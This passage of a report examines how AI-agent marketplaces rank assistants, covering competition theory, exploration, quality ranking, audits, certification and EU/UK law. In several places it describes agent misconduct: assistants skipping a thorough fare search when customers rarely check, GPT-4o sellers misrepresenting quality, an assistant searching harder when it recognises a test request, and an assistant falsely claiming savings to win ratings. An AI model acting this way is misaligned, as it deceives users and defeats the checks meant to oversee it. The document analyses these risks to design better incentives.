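These users already knew exactly how well their own assistants had done, so better information about that wouldn't solve this problem. An assistant that holds five seats while its customer decides may deserve five stars from that customer. But if most assistants do this, travellers will find flights full because of held seats that nobody will use. A ranking based on each customer's experience would still promote assistants that hold extra seats.

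Willis and colleagues present the results as a warning of possible risks, not a forecast. The assistants in their study were anonymous and couldn't communicate, and the users had no brand loyalty and could switch freely.

### When honesty pays

Honesty can be profitable because customers who discover a problem can leave. Suppose a thorough fare search costs a travel company €1 per trip, and a customer who stays is worth €20 in future profit. Skipping the search is then profitable only if the chance of losing the customer is below 5%. That chance is probably higher with programmers, who can run an agent's code, than with travellers. If only a quarter of customers who discover a problem leave, the search is worth its cost only when the chance of discovery is above 20%.

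The calculation changes with a firm that checks 100 of its 1,000 bookings a year. The travel company would save €1,000 by skipping the search on every trip, but the firm would almost certainly notice, and the company could lose a contract worth perhaps €4,000 a year.

Ratings can extend this protection to people who don't check, but they don't always work. In the simulated market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), buyers learned a product's true quality after paying and could rate the seller. The GPT-4o sellers still misrepresented quality when ratings were the only check on them. Human sellers do this too when they have little future business to lose. Lei and colleagues cite a finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave the site.

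A seller can also escape a bad reputation by using several identities. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes how one deceptive seller can cheaply run many of them, each with its own ratings. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with AI agents in markets and finds that the agents tend to behave worse when honesty conflicts with profit.

### A proof that rivalry can serve users

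*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest theoretical case for competition. It proves that a user can do well by choosing among AI providers even if every provider has the wrong goals, as long as those goals are wrong in different directions.

Let $U_i$ be what an outcome is worth to provider $i$, and $u$ what it is worth to the user. The main condition is that some set of non-negative weights $w_i$ and a constant $c$ satisfy

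$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i + c - u\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every outcome. In other words, a weighted mixture of the providers' goals comes within $\varepsilon$ of the user's. For example, suppose two travel assistants both care about the traveller, but each also gains €30 when the traveller flies with its sponsor. If every flight is with one of the two sponsors, the average of the assistants' goals is the traveller's benefit plus €15, whichever flight they take. The biases cancel and $\varepsilon$ is zero.

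In one version of the theory, each provider commits to how its AI will behave, and the user picks the one that would serve them best. Collina and colleagues proved that if a mixture of the providers' goals nearly matches the user's, then in any equilibrium the user does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than with a perfectly aligned AI. If the user were doing worse than that, any provider could win them over by offering perfectly aligned behaviour. The user would then gain by more than $2\varepsilon$, and because the mixture nearly matches the user's goals, at least one provider would also gain by making that offer, so the original situation could not have been an equilibrium.

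To test whether such mixtures exist, the researchers gave a model 100 differently worded prompts for rating films. Measured against average human ratings, the best weighted mixture of the 100 sets of ratings had about 71% to 75% less squared error than the best single set. A simple average did worse than the best single set, which suggests that the sets shared many of their errors. In small simulated markets, adding a second provider usually helped the user considerably.

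Shared biases are a serious problem for applying the theorem to real stores. If two assistants maximise only a 5% commission, both rank the €240 seat above the €190 one, and no weighted mixture of their goals ranks the cheaper seat higher. The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is then €25, so the theorem allows a loss of €50, the whole difference in price. Adding more assistants with the same commission wouldn't help. Flattery may be a shared bias too, since Cheng and colleagues found it across 11 models.

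The proof also only works if the user can recognise the best provider, because a provider that switches to perfectly aligned behaviour must win the user by doing so. But the AI agents choosing between offers in Bansal and colleagues' market mostly took the first one, and most travellers can't tell which assistant searches harder.

Two further assumptions of the theorem fit real markets only partly. The first is that providers can't change their AI's behaviour after the user has chosen, but companies often update their models. The second is that providers care what the user does even when the user picks a competitor's AI. This might be true of an airline that sponsors an assistant, but not of a developer that earns money only from its own users. Being paid only when chosen could make competition work better, because a developer would have to beat its competitors to earn anything. But if users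 judge badly, it rewards developers for making AIs that appeal to users rather than AIs that serve them well.

The closest real match is a company that tries several agents on its own tasks and signs a contract with the best. Collina and colleagues mention this case. Such buyers can also help other customers. In the effort model, suppose half of an assistant's income depends on travellers, whose choices put a weight of 0.7 on appeal, and half on firms, whose tests reduce that weight to 0.1. A developer that sells everyone the same assistant faces an average weight of 0.4 and chooses a quality of 0.6, twice what it would choose for travellers alone. Other customers benefit in this way from improvements that a developer makes once, such as fixing a fault in the booking form. But a longer fare search costs money on every trip, and the developer can switch it off for customers who never check.

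## Ways to change what ranking rewards

A developer can shorten the fare search for customers who never check, but a store could check for them by looking up the fares on sale when each assistant booked. It could then rank assistants by how much their customers overpaid. That would change step 3 of the loop, in which the operator measures use. Operators can also change which agents people see, how much they learn about each agent's popularity, and which agents get into the store. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from search engines, video sites and social media, so it applies only partly to AI agents.

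### Trial places for newcomers

*Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) proposed adding a little randomness to search results. The software shuffles the pages that nobody has visited yet and gives each place in the results a 10% chance of going to one of them. The other pages stay in order of popularity, and the top result can be exempt. In simulations, this worked better than promoting pages regardless of how well known they were, because it kept the few trial places for pages that needed them. Where the average page had 1,000 visits a day, randomness was unnecessary.

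In a live test, 962 volunteers rated jokes and quotations over 45 days. For one group, the site placed new items just below 20th place instead of leaving them to rise by popularity. The share of votes that called an item funny was about 60% higher in that group.

Suppose a store answers 100,000 flight requests a month by suggesting one assistant for each, and its current favourite serves 70% of travellers well. It reserves 10% of its suggestions for a trial of 100 newcomers, which get 100 each. If newcomers serve 50% well on average, the trial leaves about 2,000 more travellers badly served each month. But if one newcomer serves 80% well, making it the favourite for the other 90,000 requests helps 9,000 more travellers a month, enough to offset four and a half months of trials that find nothing better.

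The trial works much less well if there are many newcomers. With 1,000 of them, the store would suggest each one to only ten travellers. About 55 typical newcomers would serve eight or more travellers well by luck, and the good one would have a one-in-three chance of serving fewer than eight well. A developer could also claim extra trials by submitting one assistant under many names, so the store would need to limit trials per developer.

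Pinterest, where people save and share images, has built a system of this kind, which Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *PinEqualizer*. It selects promising new items from a variety of providers, and its ranking adds a bonus to each item's score:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\beta n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times people have seen the item, $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus and $\beta$ sets how fast it shrinks. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the bonus halves after 300 views and falls to a tenth after 9,900. An item leaves the trial when it has enough positive responses, or when even an optimistic estimate of its appeal is low. In search results, Pinterest also scales the bonus by relevance, so an item can't rise just because it is new.

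The number of successful providers on Pinterest rose by 99% between 2024 and 2025. This is a before-and-after comparison, and "successful" means only that a provider's share of engagement passed a threshold. In a more informative, long-running experiment, Pinterest showed some users nothing newer than the start of the experiment and removed an equal amount of content at random for a comparison group. Exploring new content did some harm in the short term, but the later gain in retention was larger.

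Ordinary tests tend to miss that gain. If a store gives new assistants trial places for half its users, the good ones those users discover soon appear in the other half's rankings too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by dividing both the users and the videos on a large short-video platform, so that neither group could benefit from the other's discoveries. In one group, the platform reserved places for new and little-seen videos. Over three months, roughly 50% more videos in that group than in the other reached each of several high thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million positive interactions. The researchers counted only interactions after a video's trial had ended, so the trial places didn't inflate the result.

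Both companies judged newcomers mostly by engagement, so their results don't show that trials would find the assistants with the cheapest fares.

### Ordering by estimated quality

A chart that displays download counts and also sorts by them uses popularity twice, as Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2014) point out in *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets*. In their model, based on Music Lab, the chance that the next person tries item $i$ is

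$$p_i = \frac{v_i(\alpha A_i + D_i)}{\sum_j v_j(\alpha A_j + D_j)}$$

where $v_i$ is the visibility of the item's place in the list, $A_i$ is the appeal of its name, $D_i$ is its downloads so far and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. Anyone who tries the item then downloads it with probability $q_i$, which serves as its quality. Sorting by downloads gives the largest $v$ to the items with the largest $D$.

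Abeliuk and colleagues instead chose the order that would produce the most downloads, given each item's quality. They proved that if the operator knows the true qualities, using this order and showing download counts produces at least as many downloads, on average, as any ranking that hides the counts. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2015) proved that sorting by quality eventually gives the best product the whole market. If the operator has misjudged quality, the same process can give the whole market to the wrong product.

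*Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on 1,621 people. Each person chose one of ten science stories, read it and decided whether to recommend it. The researchers estimated a story's quality by dividing its recommendations by the number of people who opened it. They ran four separate worlds of about 100 people each under each rule. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality, from 0 if all stories do equally well to nearly 1 if a single story gets everything.

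| Order of stories | Popularity shown | Average share of top story | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Estimated quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Estimated quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

When the researchers sorted stories by popularity, a different one won in each of the four worlds. When they sorted by quality but still showed popularity, the winner in every world was one of the same two stories, which were similar in quality, and results were significantly more predictable. However, they had estimated quality using data from all 16 worlds, and a real store has only one world to learn from.

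A story's place in the list strongly affected whether people opened it, but had no detectable effect on whether they recommended it afterwards. That is a good reason for a store to rank assistants by the proportion of users who recommend them rather than the number who do.

Proportions are unreliable for new assistants, so the store would have to adjust them. Pinterest's formula for choosing which new items to explore does this:

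$$\hat r = \frac{\alpha N + e}{N + n}$$

In this formula, $e$ is the number of positive responses from $n$ people, $\alpha$ is the share of positive responses the operator expects in advance, and $N$ is the number of responses that expectation counts as. Suppose 1,000 of 2,500 users recommend assistant A and 90 of 150 recommend assistant B. If the operator expects 30% and that expectation counts as 100 responses, A scores 40% and B scores 48%. A newcomer whose five users all recommend it scores 33%.

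But small samples are easy to fake. The newcomer could overtake B with 30 more false recommendations. In a chart sorted by number of recommendations, it would need about a thousand to overtake A. A store that ranks by proportions therefore has to be stricter about whose recommendations it counts.

### Hiding or capping popularity

Hiding popularity changes how people choose, which is step 2 of the loop. In the science-story experiment, it reduced the top story's share from 35% to 27% when the order depended on quality. It made no detectable difference to predictability, but the researchers calculated that they would have needed about 50 worlds per rule to detect a difference of the size they saw.

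A store could also cap the user count it shows by writing "more than 1,000 users" for every assistant above that number. If people chose in proportion to the figure they saw, an assistant with 50,000 users would lose its 25-fold advantage over one with 2,000. Travellers could still avoid an assistant that nobody uses. But cheats would need to fake just over 1,000 users to look as popular as the market leader.

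Leaving the choice to users would achieve little. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Meta document on hiding like counts. Only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

### Asking people what an agent was worth

Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, along with public and leaked evidence. Several of their examples show that ranking by a better measure can reduce engagement at first. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after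 one month but less active after two years. A store that tested a new ranking for only three weeks could easily reject one that would have kept more customers.

Operators can also survey users about individual items, for instance by asking whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. Such surveys are harder to manipulate than buttons that anyone can press, because the platform decides whom to ask. People use report and block buttons, for example, to push down content they oppose.

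Survey questions need careful wording, because most people answer 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, up to "absolutely outstanding". Few users answer surveys at all, so platforms train models to predict how the others would have answered. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. That is too weak to infer what one traveller thought, but an average over thousands of travellers could still be useful if the errors cancel.

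In a 15-day test, Facebook ranked political posts using predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Workshop participants reported that some surveys predicted long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

A store could survey travellers three months after a trip, once they have seen the cheaper fares. This would come much closer to measuring endorsed value than asking for a rating when they book, but it would be slow. About 400 answers give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so if one customer in ten replies, the store has to ask 4,000. A new agent may not have that many customers in its first year.

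Agents can also influence such ratings in ways that a video can't. An assistant could spend three months reminding its customer how much money it had saved them, whether or not it had. A store would help correct this by telling the customer the actual fares, but it has no equivalent fact to offer someone rating a companion.

Broader questions about wellbeing are even harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to a ranking usually move measures of wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each of two groups. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works", and a question about overpaying for flights is narrow enough.

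### Checking results

When a result can be checked, the store does not have to rely on customers' opinions. Suppose an assistant saves €1 per booking by skipping the thorough search. If the store checks a share $a$ of bookings and charges the developer $F$ for each overpriced one it finds, skipping the search pays only when $aF$ is below €1. If the store checks one booking in 100, a charge of €100 is enough to remove the gain. If each check costs the store €2, checking costs an average of 2 cents per booking.

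The checks should use real bookings, since an assistant might recognise a test request and search harder than usual. The store would also have to save the fares on sale at the time of each booking, because they change by the hour. Even a thorough assistant will sometimes miss a cheaper seat, so it would be fairer to lower the rank of assistants that overpay on average than to fine every miss.

OpenRouter already ranks AI services partly by checked results, using quality tiers for tool calls. But a holiday plan is much harder to check than the format of a tool call.

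### Deciding what gets in

Admission rules act on step 1 of the loop, before ranking. A security review can keep out agents that steal passwords, but it will also reject harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 listings are harmful, and a scanner catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful listings and 99 harmless ones. The developers of the harmless listings need an explanation and a way to appeal.

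Certification goes further, because an independent tester confirms that an agent does what its listing claims. It would suit structured fields like those Wang tested. A certified field might read "airlines searched: 40".

A certificate applies to the version that the tester saw, and a developer can switch to a cheaper model the next day. The store could require a new test after every significant change, but this would discourage small improvements too. Testing also costs small developers more per customer. A €5,000 test costs €5 per customer for an assistant with 1,000 customers and half a cent for one with a million. Like OpenRouter's tiers, a certificate gives developers no reason to do much better than the minimum. If the developer pays the tester, the tester has a reason to be lenient.

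Removing listings with false download counts creates a cheap way to attack a competitor, because anyone can buy fake downloads for a rival's assistant and then report the listing. A safer rule is to subtract the suspicious downloads and remove a listing only if there is evidence that its developer was responsible.

### What the law requires

Three EU laws deal with ranking. The Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since 2020, covers services through which businesses reach consumers. Such a service must state the main parameters of its ranking and why some matter more than others. It must also disclose whether payment affects rank and how it treats its own products, although the Regulation doesn't forbid it from favouring them. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to tell users the main parameters of their recommendations. The Digital Markets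 Act forbids companies from favouring their own products in ranking, but it applies only to "gatekeepers", large companies that the European Commission has designated for particular services.

None of these laws was written with agents in mind. The table gives a reading of their definitions, which courts could interpret differently.

| Service | Platform-to-Business Regulation | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act |
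|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's and Google's app stores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent directory in a chatbot | Probably | Probably, unless the operator is small | Only if designated |
| Marketplace for businesses only | No | Possibly | Only if designated |
| Leaderboard | Probably not | Probably not | Only if designated |
| Router for developers | Probably not | Probably not | Only if designated |

The Platform-to-Business Regulation defines ranking as relative prominence, whatever the technology, so it may cover the suggestions ChatGPT makes in conversation as well as the order of its directory. Leaderboards mostly fall outside the regulation because they publish their own scores and don't connect sellers with consumers. A router like OpenRouter mainly serves developers and passes on their requests, so the rules on consumer marketplaces and public platforms don't fit it well.

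The Commission has proposed repealing the Regulation as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which was before two committees in spring 2026, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. In June, negotiations between Parliament and the member states had not begun, and Parliament expected a study of the repeal in October, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. The Regulation is therefore very probably still in force in late 2026. The repeal would also affect the Digital Markets Act, which borrows some of the Regulation's definitions. Göhsl (2026) argues in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that legislators would have to reopen that Act first, and should use the opportunity to adapt it to AI.

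In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Apple and Google as having "strategic market status" in mobile platforms, which lets it impose binding rules on them for five years. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* explains that the voluntary commitments the CMA has accepted on ranking are legally weaker than formal requirements, though the CMA could impose such requirements if the companies break the commitments. Google's *An update on the CMA's assessment of our mobile ecosystem* (2026) describes its existing practices as fair and transparent, so its commitments may not change much.

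The British commitments apply to a travel assistant in Apple's store but not to the same assistant in ChatGPT's directory. The CMA says it is monitoring the emergence of AI on mobile platforms and may act if concerns arise.

### Whether to publish the rule

Operators often object that publishing a ranking rule helps people game it. The Platform-to-Business Regulation partly accommodates this objection by not requiring services to disclose their algorithms or details that would let someone harm consumers by manipulating the results. Cunningham and colleagues found no strong evidence about whether transparency affects user retention, and they don't settle how much it affects gaming.

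The effort model suggests that keeping a ranking's weights secret can lower quality. If the weight on appeal is 0.3, developers who know this choose a quality of 0.7, but developers who wrongly believe the weight is 0.7 choose a quality of 0.3. Secrecy helps users only if developers underestimate the weight on appeal. It also favours large companies, which can work out the weights by testing many variants, as Meta could on Arena.

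The objection is much stronger for the parts of a ranking that detect cheating. If a store announces that it ignores downloads from accounts less than 30 days old, cheats will use accounts 31 days old. The store should keep that rule secret, along with which bookings it will check. But it can safely announce that it ranks assistants by how close their fares come to the cheapest available, because the main way developers can exploit that rule is to find cheaper seats.
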